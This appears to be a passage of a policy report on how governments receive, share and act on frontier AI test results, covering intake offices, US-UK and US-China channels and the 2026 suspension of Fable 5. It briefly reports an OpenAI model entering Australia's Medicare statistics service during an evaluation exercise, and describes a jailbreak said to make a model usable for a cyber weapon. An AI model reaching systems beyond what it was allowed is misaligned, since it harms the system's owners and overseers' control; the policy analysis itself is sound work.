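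A developer also has to know that sending the report is legal. Hersman warns that export control laws restrict the sharing of some weapons-related information, so a company may find it safer to say nothing. The office should arrange written permission in advance for the kinds of findings it wants, because a lawyer who first considers the problem when a report is urgent will probably tell the company to wait.

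When a report arrives, the office should acknowledge it at once with a reference number and the time of receipt. The developer then has proof of when it reported if a deadline is disputed, and can tell quickly if a message has gone missing. Within one working day, an official should tell the developer who is reading the report, which agencies have copies and when the first questions will come. For an urgent report, someone should phone back within an hour.

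Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs before allowing for holidays and illness. In a 15-person office, that would be about a third of the staff, and they would mostly be waiting for calls. It would be cheaper to use a government operations centre that already runs around the clock. Its staff would need only a one-page list of questions: whether an attack is under way, whether anyone outside the company has the model, and whether the danger can wait until morning. If it can't, they would wake the CAISI official on call.

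Hersman recommends exercises in which officials and developers practise responding to a crisis together. One of these should begin with an unannounced call on a Sunday night, using an invented report like the one on Dunlin 4. The organisers could measure how long it took to reach someone who understood the result, and how much longer it took to reach someone who could act on it.

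## When several governments want the same results

An American intake office would cover only one of the countries where people use American models. An attacker can use a model to attack networks in any country, and a virus would spread beyond the country where someone made it. Other governments have good reason to want the same results, so someone has to decide which of them get a report and in what order.

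### Three ways to share

In the simplest arrangement, the developer reports to each government itself. EU law works this way for models on the European market. OpenAI did something similar voluntarily in 2025, when it worked with UK AISI for several months on safeguards against biological misuse. According to CyberScoop, it gave the institute safeguard prototypes, models without safeguards, and internal policy guidance. Microsoft has signed testing agreements with both the American and British institutes, according to Geo News (*Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*).

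Direct reporting lets each government ask its own questions without depending on another's goodwill. But developers have to deal with several offices, and they will probably share the most with governments that have legal powers, a large market or skilled testers. A small country with none of these may get nothing.

A developer can report once to its home government, which passes the results on, instead of reporting to each government separately. If five developers each reported to ten governments, there would be 50 channels to secure and staff. If one government received all the reports and informed the other nine, there would be 14. The home government can also add intelligence and remove details that the others don't need. However, it can delay, soften or withhold results, and the other governments may never find out.

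The third arrangement is for testing institutes to develop and try out tests together, sharing their methods but not their findings. Each institute then runs the tests on whatever models it can access. This makes scores easier to compare and doesn't require a government to reveal what it knows about its own companies. But an institute without access to a new model still couldn't test it.

Britain and the United States have mixed these arrangements. Their ministers signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024 under which the two institutes would align their methods, run at least one joint test on a publicly available model, consider exchanging staff, and share information about models' capabilities and risks. The institutes soon went beyond this by jointly testing two models before release, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. As the two governments described it, the memorandum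 was a plan for cooperation that gave neither institute a right of access to models. Both got access through the developers. The memorandum also did not settle which country would test first.

The international network of institutes is closer to the third arrangement. Nine countries and the EU launched it in November 2024, without China. Its first joint exercise used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download, so no member needed the developer's permission. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. As the new name suggests, the network compares ways of testing, and it would need a different kind of agreement to circulate confidential findings about unreleased models.

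Such an agreement looks unlikely for now. In September 2026 Prime Minister Burnham called for a "single set of global principles and standards", while Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Burnham can try again next year, when Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. He has said AI will be central to the presidency, enikos.gr reports.

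### The request that American agencies test first

In late September 2026 Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI new models until US agencies had tested them. Its sources were a person with knowledge of the matter and a senior American official. The official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

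A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose account Business Standard carried. In its formal statement, the British government said only that AISI continued to work closely with the US government and the companies. Both companies declined to comment, and the White House did not immediately reply. There is therefore good evidence of the request from officials on both sides, but neither government had confirmed it on the record.

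Earlier that month, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have access to Anthropic's latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had said that only a set of US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to extend access to others, including international partners. AISI's lack of access is consistent with the reported request but doesn't prove that the request caused it. De Zoete also wrote that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, so British early access had not ended altogether.

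The White House had already influenced who got a model first. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 initially only to government-approved partners. The earliest withheld government message about cleared partners has the same date, so the messages may well have been about GPT-5.6.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give AISI models before release. Reuters relayed the story but had not received responses from the administration, OpenAI or Anthropic (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). AISI has since published results for a pre-release OpenAI model, which makes the reversal more believable. But those results are also consistent with a policy of letting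 Britain test a model once American agencies have finished.

### Is it safer to test at home first?

The security case for testing at home first is that every organisation with access to a powerful model is another place from which someone could steal or misuse it. The home government can also check the developer's security before the model goes abroad, and start repairing its own networks while few people know what the model can do. If a model finds serious flaws in software that American agencies use, those agencies would understandably want to fix the flaws before foreign officials learn of them.

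This is a better argument for delaying a wide release than for delaying a British test. AISI can test a model on a simulated network while the weights stay with the developer. Some risk remains, since testers may use a version without safeguards and may learn about real flaws. But an ally's testing institute poses a much smaller risk than hundreds of commercial partners.

Allies that get a model after US agencies have less time to prepare. If US agencies used their full 30 days under Executive Order 14409, Britain's AISI counted as a trusted partner, and partners got the model a week before the public, the United States would have 37 days to prepare and Britain would have seven.

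A week is long enough for some tests. Eleven runs of Zero Energy at GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours would take almost 20 days in sequence, but testers can run them in parallel. A week is far too short for a study like the months-long laboratory trial with novices. A British health official would have to rely on American or company results for biology, or wait until after release.

Allies also lose an independent check, and so do Americans, since AISI has kept publishing its results while CAISI's reports have been halted. If AISI could test only after American agencies had finished, it might find a problem too late for the developer to fix before release.

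Governments could avoid much of the dispute by separating access to the report from access to the model. A main report without exploits or laboratory protocols carries little of the risk that comes with access to the model. The developer could send it to the home government and close allies on the same day, even if only the home government could test the model at first. That head start should have a fixed limit, such as five working days, so that a slow review doesn't use up the other governments' time.

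After an incident, the order in which governments are told should depend on who is in danger. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model entered Australia's Medicare statistics service in June during an internal training and evaluation exercise. Australia should have been among the first to know, because it ran the affected system.

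### American secrets and European reports

EU rules may require a developer to report a result that American secrecy law forbids it to disclose. Suppose the NSA runs classified tests on a company's model and tells the company that the model can break into well-defended networks. The result belongs in the company's Model Report to the EU, but an employee who sent it could face prosecution. If the company leaves it out, European officials may believe the report is complete.

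The timing is less of a problem, because the American review should be over by the time the Model Report is due. The earlier notice to the Commission is about training compute, which the classified test does not measure. But if a company offers a model only to American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, the European report may not be due until much later, if ever, even though the model could still be used to attack Europeans.

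Developers can avoid most of the conflict over content by running their own tests. The NSA's score is secret, but a developer's score on its own unclassified test of the same ability usually isn't, and it can go into the Model Report in full. The developer should also base its reasons for releasing the model on evidence that the AI Office can see, because the office couldn't check an argument that rests on a secret American score.

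If only the classified benchmark reveals a danger, the US government itself would have to share the result. It can do this legally under a 2007 agreement that protects classified information exchanged with EU institutions, including the Commission. But European officials may not know what to ask for, because even the American framework's reporting requirements are undisclosed (Channel Insider, *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests*, 2026).

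### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Sharing results is hardest between rivals, because the recipient might use them to attack or to catch up. Even so, the United States and China have agreed to exchange some information about AI. In May 2026 the two governments decided to hold talks, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York and kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

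After Trump met Xi Jinping on 25 September, the White House announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) China published almost the same wording the next day but wrote "AI", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

On an ordinary reading, the channel would cover an AI agent that breaks into a Chinese network but not a test showing that a model could, so evaluation results seem to fall outside it. The dialogue leaves more room for discussing tests. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would mean sharing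 methods without findings. EconoTimes notes that China's public summary did not list the subject, so this was only an American expectation.

Even the meaning of "incident" is unsettled. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in the US or China could trigger a notice. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two countries to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A breach like the one at Medicare would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's, because OpenAI found no evidence that anyone's individual records had been accessed.

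Triolo's test is better for preventing a crisis, since a government that discovers an unexplained intruder may not wait to see how much damage it does. Christopher LaRoche warns, in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. But notices about every trivial intrusion would soon annoy both governments. A reasonable threshold would be access to private data or control of a system belonging to someone in the other country.

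Triolo also points out that both governments first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must do so, according to The Straits Times. Without prompt domestic reports, the information shared through the channel would be out of date. Australia waited 84 days to hear of the Medicare breach, and China would have waited at least as long if the affected system had been in Shanghai.

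Progress since September has been slow. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reported that on 3 October, a week after the announcement, the United States was still preparing to propose a notification system. By 17 November, public statements had not explained who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later and promised more cooperation on AI, but *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, in The Straits Times, reported no major breakthrough.

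Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that the written statements from the talks did not include this. Such an agreement also has little to do with reporting test results. The leaders may return to the subject in December, when they are expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

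The two countries will also need people with similar expertise at each end of the channel. At talks in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. A diplomat may be the right person to prevent retaliation, but someone also has to know which computer the agent is using and how to cut it off.

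### What a state could tell a rival

A fact is reasonably safe to share if it helps the other side prevent harm without helping it build a better model or attack more effectively. The judgements below apply that test.

| Information | What a rival could gain | Share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Time and target of an accidental attack, the network addresses used, and whether it has stopped | Little, because the victim can find much of this in its own logs | Yes, immediately |
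| Ways to keep an AI agent inside its test environment | Safer tests | Yes |
| A dangerous result for an open-weight model | Little, because anyone can download and test the model | Usually |
| Methods for getting the highest possible score from a model | More capable use of its own models | Rarely |
| Test scores of an unreleased model | Knowledge of how far ahead the developer is and what is worth stealing | No |
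| Working exploits or details of how a developer protects its weights | Direct help with an attack or theft | No |

The details of an accidental attack also help the recipient decide whether to believe the notice. A government that had attacked on purpose could claim that an AI agent did it by mistake. The recipient can compare the times and addresses with its own records, and see whether the intrusion stops when the sender promised it would. These checks would not prove that the attack was accidental, but they would be better evidence than an apology.

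Open-weight models may be the best place to start sharing actual findings. UK AISI and CAISI already test Chinese ones. If they found that such a model could help novices make a virus, China would be in as much danger as anyone else, and its government could press the developer to make the next version safer. The testers could describe the result and leave out the model's most dangerous answers. This would reveal something about how well they can test, but the model itself is already public.

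A similar result for an unreleased American model would be much harder to share. American officials could encourage every country to check orders for synthetic DNA more carefully, which would reduce the danger without revealing the model's score. But if they wanted Chinese hospitals to prepare for a particular kind of outbreak, they would have to disclose part of the finding.

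## What a government can do with a report

A government that learns of a dangerous capability can do anything from asking questions to ordering the model off the market. In the United States, the milder steps need little or no new law, but the legal basis for the most severe is disputed.

### From finder to defender

Kraprayoon and colleagues modelled their early-warning system partly on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the usual way of handling flaws in software. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the product's maker privately and gives it time, often 90 days, to fix the problem before publishing. If several makers' products have the same flaw, a coordinator helps them release their fixes together.

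In the AI version, the finder may be the developer, a government tester, a hired evaluator or an independent researcher. The coordinator forwards the report to the working group for that kind of threat, which checks the claim, plans a response and brings in the defenders, who may be agencies, software makers or other AI companies. The aim is to give the defenders as much time as possible before the public learns of the capability.

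The invented report on Dunlin 4 could go through this process as follows. It arrives on Monday, 15 March 2027. The coordinator sees that nobody outside Example Labs has the model and that selected partners will get it in four weeks, so the report is urgent but not an emergency. The cyber working group gets it the same day. With the company's consent, government testers run the model without safeguards on a network that Example Labs has never seen. Meanwhile, CISA drafts advice on stopping an attacker who already has an employee's login. Example Labs is due to retest its filter by 5 April. The group then has a week to decide whether to ask the company to postpone the partners' access.

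An AI capability differs from a software flaw in several ways. A software maker can usually fix a flaw in its product, but an AI developer often cannot remove a capability from its model. Example Labs can train Dunlin 4 to refuse, but anyone who steals the weights or finds a jailbreak can still use the capability, and a competitor's next model may have it too. Other people, such as the administrators of thousands of company networks, therefore have to make most of the repairs.

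The time limit is also different, because a researcher can give a slow software maker another month, but nobody can postpone the day another company's model catches up. For cyber capabilities, UK AISI's estimate that open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months is a better guide to the deadline than any period the parties agree on. Secrecy delays attackers only while they don't know about the ability or can't get a model that has it.

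AI developers also have less reason to report than software makers, who know that the researcher who found a flaw will eventually publish it. An AI developer that tests its own model can keep the results to itself, which makes reports from outside evaluators particularly valuable.

A capability is in one respect easier to deal with than a flaw, because defenders can sometimes use it too. If a model can find weaknesses in a web browser, the browser's maker can use it to find them before an attacker gets access to the model.

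### Sorting by urgency

CISA already has a method for deciding which software flaws to deal with first, and Kraprayoon and colleagues suggest that government and industry develop an equivalent for AI. They suggest escalating a case to the White House if it threatens hundreds or thousands of deaths.

A coordinator should order reports by how much time defenders have to spare as well as by severity, because some defences take much longer than others. The spare time is the estimated time until attackers could have the ability, minus the time defenders need to prepare. If attackers could use a new hacking ability in eight weeks and defenders need three weeks, defenders have five weeks to spare. If a biological ability could reach attackers in nine months but the vaccine would take a year, defenders are already three months late. The biology report should go first, even though its danger is further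 away.

Both estimates will be rough, and the coordinator should revise them when the developer changes its release date or a competitor publishes a similar result.

### Six responses

The table lists the main responses from mildest to most severe. A government can combine them and doesn't have to try the milder ones first.

| Response | When it fits | Legal authority in the United States |
|---|---|---|
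| Acknowledge the report and ask for more | Always | None if the developer answers willingly; a statute, or an order based on one, to compel an answer |
| Run government tests | The result is surprising or the developer's test was weak | The developer's consent, unless the model is on public sale |
| Warn defenders | They can prepare without using the model | None for advice; CISA can issue binding directives to civilian agencies |
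| Give defenders early access | The model can help them find or fix weaknesses | The developer's consent, and a licence if export controls apply |
| Ask for a delay | Defenders need longer than the release date allows | None, since the developer can refuse |
| Restrict release or use | Severe harm is likely and the developer will not prevent it | No general licensing power; the government has used export controls |

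The AI Act gives the European Commission the power to compel answers, but American officials' legal authority to do so is less certain. Kraprayoon and colleagues warned in 2024 that courts might reject President Biden's use of the Defense Production Act to require reports.

Government testers should run the same test on the reported model and its competitors. If three other companies' models can already do the same thing, delaying the reported model achieves little, and warning defenders becomes more urgent. The developer usually can't make this comparison as well as the government can, because it has no access to its competitors' unreleased models.

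A government can warn the public without publishing the test results. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said that advanced AI hacking capabilities would become broadly available within a year. CyberScoop notes that the agencies did not specifically cite secret sources for this prediction. Any warning can still tip off attackers, especially if it singles out an obscure product, so officials may want to include the advice in a broader list.

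Early access works best for people who maintain widely used software, because one repair protects many organisations. A hospital would get little from early access to a model that is good at virology, and would be better off with a warning.

If the government asks for a delay, it should say what defenders will do with the time and when the request ends. Otherwise a two-week pause can continue because no official wants to be responsible for ending it.

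The most severe step is an emergency order. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a legislative blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would let named senior officials immediately halt a model's development, internal use or release, or recall it after release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to grant the extension, and the order would also lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period.

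Seventy-two hours is short for a biology finding, but the government would only have to file its case by then. The blueprint is less convincing on imminence. A government may have good evidence that releasing an open-weight model will cause severe harm in a year, when it will be too late to recall the model. Congress could address this by letting courts consider whether a release is irreversible.

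### What goes back to the developer

A developer that sends a report and hears nothing back has little reason to improve the next one. It also can't fix a weakness that the government has found but hasn't told it about.

The most useful thing a government can give a developer in return is often its own test result. A bare "pass" or "fail" would be of little use. Officials could share the score, the number of attempts, the token budget and the kind of task on which the model did better than in the developer's tests, all without revealing the tasks themselves. If the government's score is much higher than the developer's, the developer's other results may also be too low.

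Agencies can also say who is trying to steal or misuse models. On 8 September, the NSA, FBI and CISA issued a public advisory about Chinese AI companies "distilling" American models (NSA, 2026). Distillation means sending a model a very large number of questions and training another model on its answers. A public advisory reaches engineers without security clearance, but the accused companies can read it too, so details such as the accounts involved are better sent privately.

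A government needs a contract with a developer before it can share some kinds of information in return. Kraprayoon and colleagues recommend information-sharing and access agreements, which the Department of Homeland Security has used most often. These agreements can keep a company's information confidential, bar its use in antitrust cases and limit who else sees it. A coordinator outside government that passed safety information from one developer to another might need its own protection from antitrust claims.

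Government tests of a reported model may also turn up real flaws in other companies' software. American agencies already use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose such a flaw or keep it for intelligence work. Disclosure should be the strong default for flaws found this way, because developers will share fewer findings if they expect an agency to exploit them.

### The cryptography disclosures

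The cryptography warnings of 2 December 2026 show part of this process. AI companies told the government about the danger privately and helped assess it before the agencies warned the public.

In a calmer joint statement, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director concluded that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". They called for faster upgrades and, according to The Paypers, said they were increasing contact with companies in finance, energy, health care and other critical sectors.

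In its own statement, the NSA said that the discoveries, alongside quantum computing, posed a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. It urged operators of the most sensitive military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, designed to resist quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA's guidance also told these operators to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods. Some of these methods are widely used to secure websites, sign software and protect cryptocurrencies.

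The two statements are compatible. "No immediate and widespread threat" does not rule out a threat that is immediate but narrow, or widespread but some years away. The NSA was also addressing people who must keep secrets for a long time, and it pointed out that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. If a system takes four years to convert and its data must stay secret for ten years after that, an attack that becomes practical at any time in the next 14 years could expose some of it. The operator of an ordinary online shop has much less to lose if old messages are decrypted.

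The guidance doesn't reveal which method is weak. The NSA did not say that the methods on its list had been broken, and none of them had been approved for national security systems anyway. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal story, reports experts' view that AI is increasing the risk to older methods such as 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography. The concern is reasonable, but it does not show that the companies had found a way to break elliptic-curve cryptography.

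Several important facts remain unknown:

- which companies made the discoveries, and which systems they affect
- whether an attack would work on today's computers, and what it would cost
- when the companies told the government, and how long the joint assessment took
- which defenders received details before the public warning

Cloudflare, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and four other companies publicly supported the US government's advice to upgrade encryption systems. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said that his company had been briefed and that it was "a big deal", according to La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. The companies' support makes it less likely that the agencies invented or greatly exaggerated the problem, though some of these companies also sell products that help with the transition.

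Anthropic's papers on lattice cryptography, published two days earlier on 30 November, describe a theoretical attack on structured lattices, a family of mathematical problems that some newer encryption relies on. Anthropic shared the work with outside cryptographers and the government before publishing, and said it had no practical consequences for today's security systems. A US official told the Wall Street Journal that the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery.

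The papers complicate the NSA's advice, because important post-quantum standards use structured lattices, and Anthropic said its results lowered its long-term confidence in them. But the NSA's guidance left those standards unchanged. Moving to them still makes sense if the attack stays theoretical, since quantum computers threaten the older methods more directly. Organisations should also be able to replace the new methods.

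The government was able to respond quickly because it had already planned the transition. An order Trump signed in June set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems and gave agencies until 2035 to finish, and the NSA (2026) announced further measures on 1 October. The December discoveries gave officials a reason to speed up. If the discoveries had concerned a danger with no defense ready, such as a new way to make a virus, defenders could have done much less with a warning.

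### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department took much more severe action against Anthropic on 12 June 2026. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Mythos 5 or its safeguarded version, Fable 5. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

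The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort its customers by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Simon Willison, a programmer who was querying Fable 5 about once a minute, logged losing access at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time (Willison, 2026), less than five hours after the letter arrived.

#### The evidence

The order followed a report about the model's safeguards from outside the company. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the account of David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak that made a cyber weapon usable. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused.

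Anthropic described a much less serious problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, the jailbreak had revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without one. Anthropic also said the US government and UK AISI were among those who had tested Fable's safeguards before its release.

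Anthropic later compared models on the one vulnerability for which the report showed an exploit. It reported that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the demonstration itself was poor evidence of a special danger.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and its comparison does not prove it. A jailbreak that gets past a filter on an easy task might also work on a harder one, and the model behind Fable's filter was more capable than most of the models it was compared with. The government would have had a strong case if its testers had used the same jailbreak to get an attack that only Fable could carry out, but it has published no such result. On the public evidence, the jailbreak justified an urgent request to repair the filter, but not a worldwide shutdown.

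#### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs an export licence. Just Security notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They take effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that the letter cited two authorities. One is a regulation on exports for military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, although the order covered foreign nationals from every country. The other is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

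The main legal question is whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. The government's case is strongest for model weights, because they are technology that a company can hand over. But Fable's customers never received the weights; they sent questions to Anthropic's servers and got answers. Export controls have traditionally not covered foreign use of American online software. Rozenshtein points out that the House passed a bill in January to extend them to remote access, which suggests many members doubted that existing law covered it.

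The government could argue that some answers are controlled technology, for example if they contain information needed to build a cyber weapon. It could also argue that distillation lets foreign companies copy a model by using it. The Harvard Law Review essay finds the distillation argument weak, since the rules do not treat releasing ordinary compiled software as an export merely because someone could laboriously reconstruct its source code. Rozenshtein calls the legal framework plausible on its face, while the essay describes the directive's backing as "novel and uncertain". A company challenged the order in a federal court in Washington on 23 June.

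The R Street Institute, a think tank, objects that export controls work only where goods pass through physical chokepoints. The government had a chokepoint here, because Anthropic controlled the servers and complied the same evening. The tool's weakness was imprecision. An order about foreigners cut off Americans' access and barred some of the engineers who might have repaired the filter. R Street's objection would be decisive for an open-weight model, because nobody can switch off copies that people have already downloaded.

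#### How it ended

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. In the last week of June, the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic began restoring access to Fable 5 the next day.

Anthropic had by then worked closely with the government to train a new filter to block the behaviour in the report. Lutnick wrote that the company had also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that he kept the option of reimposing the restrictions. In public, he said the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). That explanation gives other companies little idea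 how to avoid the same treatment.

Under ARI's proposed emergency power, the order would have lapsed on Monday, 15 June at 5:21 p.m. unless the government had gone to court. Officials could still have acted on Friday evening, but they would have needed to show a judge more than a verbal description of a jailbreak. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a law sets out a fair, transparent process based on technical facts.

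The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the suspension affects companies' willingness to comply with Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed ten days before the letter. A developer might reasonably worry that a candid report will lead to a shutdown, and might also restrict what its partners can tell the government about its models. A promise not to punish developers for reporting would help only if it covered export controls as well as fines.

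### Whether the government is holding back releases

ARI claims in the executive summary of its blueprint that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", but does not name the models there.

GPT-5.6 is a much better example than Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because Anthropic had already released Fable when the government intervened. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request in late June and delayed the full public launch. Sam Altman said this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". The request may have had no legal force, but it came from an administration that had shut down a competitor's models less than two weeks earlier.

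Some evidence suggests that the government has intervened in other releases. The 28 withheld messages about cleared partners don't show how many releases it affected, because several may concern the same model. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos 5.1 to American organisations is consistent with a government hold, but the company may have had its own reasons for a slow release. OpenAI reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests, so that case isn't evidence of government intervention.

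The public evidence shows that the administration has delayed or limited access to some models, but not that it regularly prevents releases. ARI's claim about the criteria is better supported, because the framework and its threshold are still secret and Lutnick gave no reason in his letter for the most severe intervention so far.

Officials could make the claim easier to check without revealing any test results. Every three months, they could publish the number of releases they had asked companies to delay or restrict, the length of each delay and the general reason, such as cyber or biological risk. They could also require a senior official to send a written explanation to any company still waiting after 30 days.

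## Voluntary promises, legal duties and the checking of reports

A developer that finds a dangerous ability a month before launch may lose money by reporting it. Officials might ask for a delay, as they did with GPT-5.6, or impose restrictions that take the model off the market, as happened to Fable 5. Many companies would report anyway, but a reporting system also has to work when a company's leaders are tempted not to.

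A company that cared only about money would report if

D < q × F

where D is the cost of the delay, F is the cost of being caught hiding the result, and q is the chance of being caught. Suppose an invented company expects a new model to earn an extra $5 million a day, and a report would delay the launch by 30 days. Reporting then costs $150 million. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill with a 72-hour deadline for incidents, sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation for each day. If the company hid a single reportable event for 60 days, it would owe at most $60 million, so hiding would be cheaper even if discovery was certain. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. With a turnover of $10 billion, the company would risk $300 million, and reporting would pay if the chance of discovery was above 50%.

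These calculations leave out lawsuits, lost contracts and angry employees, which are all further reasons not to hide results. They also assume that the report causes the delay. If most reports lead only to questions and further tests, D is small and even a modest penalty may be enough to deter hiding.

### Promises and laws compared

Voluntary reporting can start as soon as a developer and the government agree to it. CAISI has had testing agreements since 2024, whereas the Commerce Department's reporting rule was proposed but never adopted. But reports may still arrive slowly under a voluntary agreement. OpenAI chose to give 27 days' warning about Astra, and another developer could have chosen to give none.

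People may also speak more freely when the law doesn't require them to. An engineer can phone a government tester about a result that nobody understands yet, without waiting for the company's lawyers. But companies tend to be least open about the things that could hurt them. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, written in late 2024, cites an assessment of the promises companies made to the White House in 2023. According to that assessment, the companies had made progress on red-teaming and cybersecurity but had more to do on public reporting of their systems' capabilities.

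Voluntary agreements are also easier to change. Two parties can add a new kind of test in a week, while Congress might take years to amend a law. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by leaving the technical details to an agency, though writing regulations still takes months.

The main advantage of a legal duty is that it covers companies that would rather not take part. Meta, for example, was not among the five companies with CAISI agreements in May 2026. A reluctant company can still submit a vague report, so the law has to specify what a report must contain. The law will also have little power over a foreign developer that does no business in the country.

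A common duty is also fairer to honest companies. If one developer reports a bad result and delays its launch while a rival keeps quiet and launches, the honest one loses customers. Representative Scott Peters, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, praised its "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Uniform duties burden small companies more, so the bill reserves the most expensive ones for the largest developers.

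Supporters of legal duties also expect them to outlast a change of government, but the American record is mixed. President Trump revoked Biden's mandatory reporting order on his first day back in office (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). CAISI's voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI survived, though CAISI later renegotiated them. The 2023 promises looked less secure. When FedScoop asked 16 signatories after the 2024 election whether they would keep their promises, only some explicitly said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

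An act of Congress would be harder to undo than an executive order or a promise. Even so, a president who disliked the law could leave the responsible office unstaffed or tell it to stop publishing.

A sensible division would be for the law to require companies to report facts that are easy to define, such as a theft of model weights or a score above a stated threshold, and for voluntary agreements to cover model access and early, uncertain findings. Companies would then have to report a minimum and could share more under the agreements.

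### The White House Accord

The administration has so far preferred promises. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has four layers:

- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and stop models from hacking
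- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment
- an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the others

The board committee will "receive reports" from the internal teams and the outside auditors, according to the Accord text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). None of the four layers involves sending test results, incident notices or audit reports to the government. Companies also do not have to publish their audit results and face no penalties for breaking the Accord, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. Kumari's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord does not set up a government-appointed auditor or a common way of testing.

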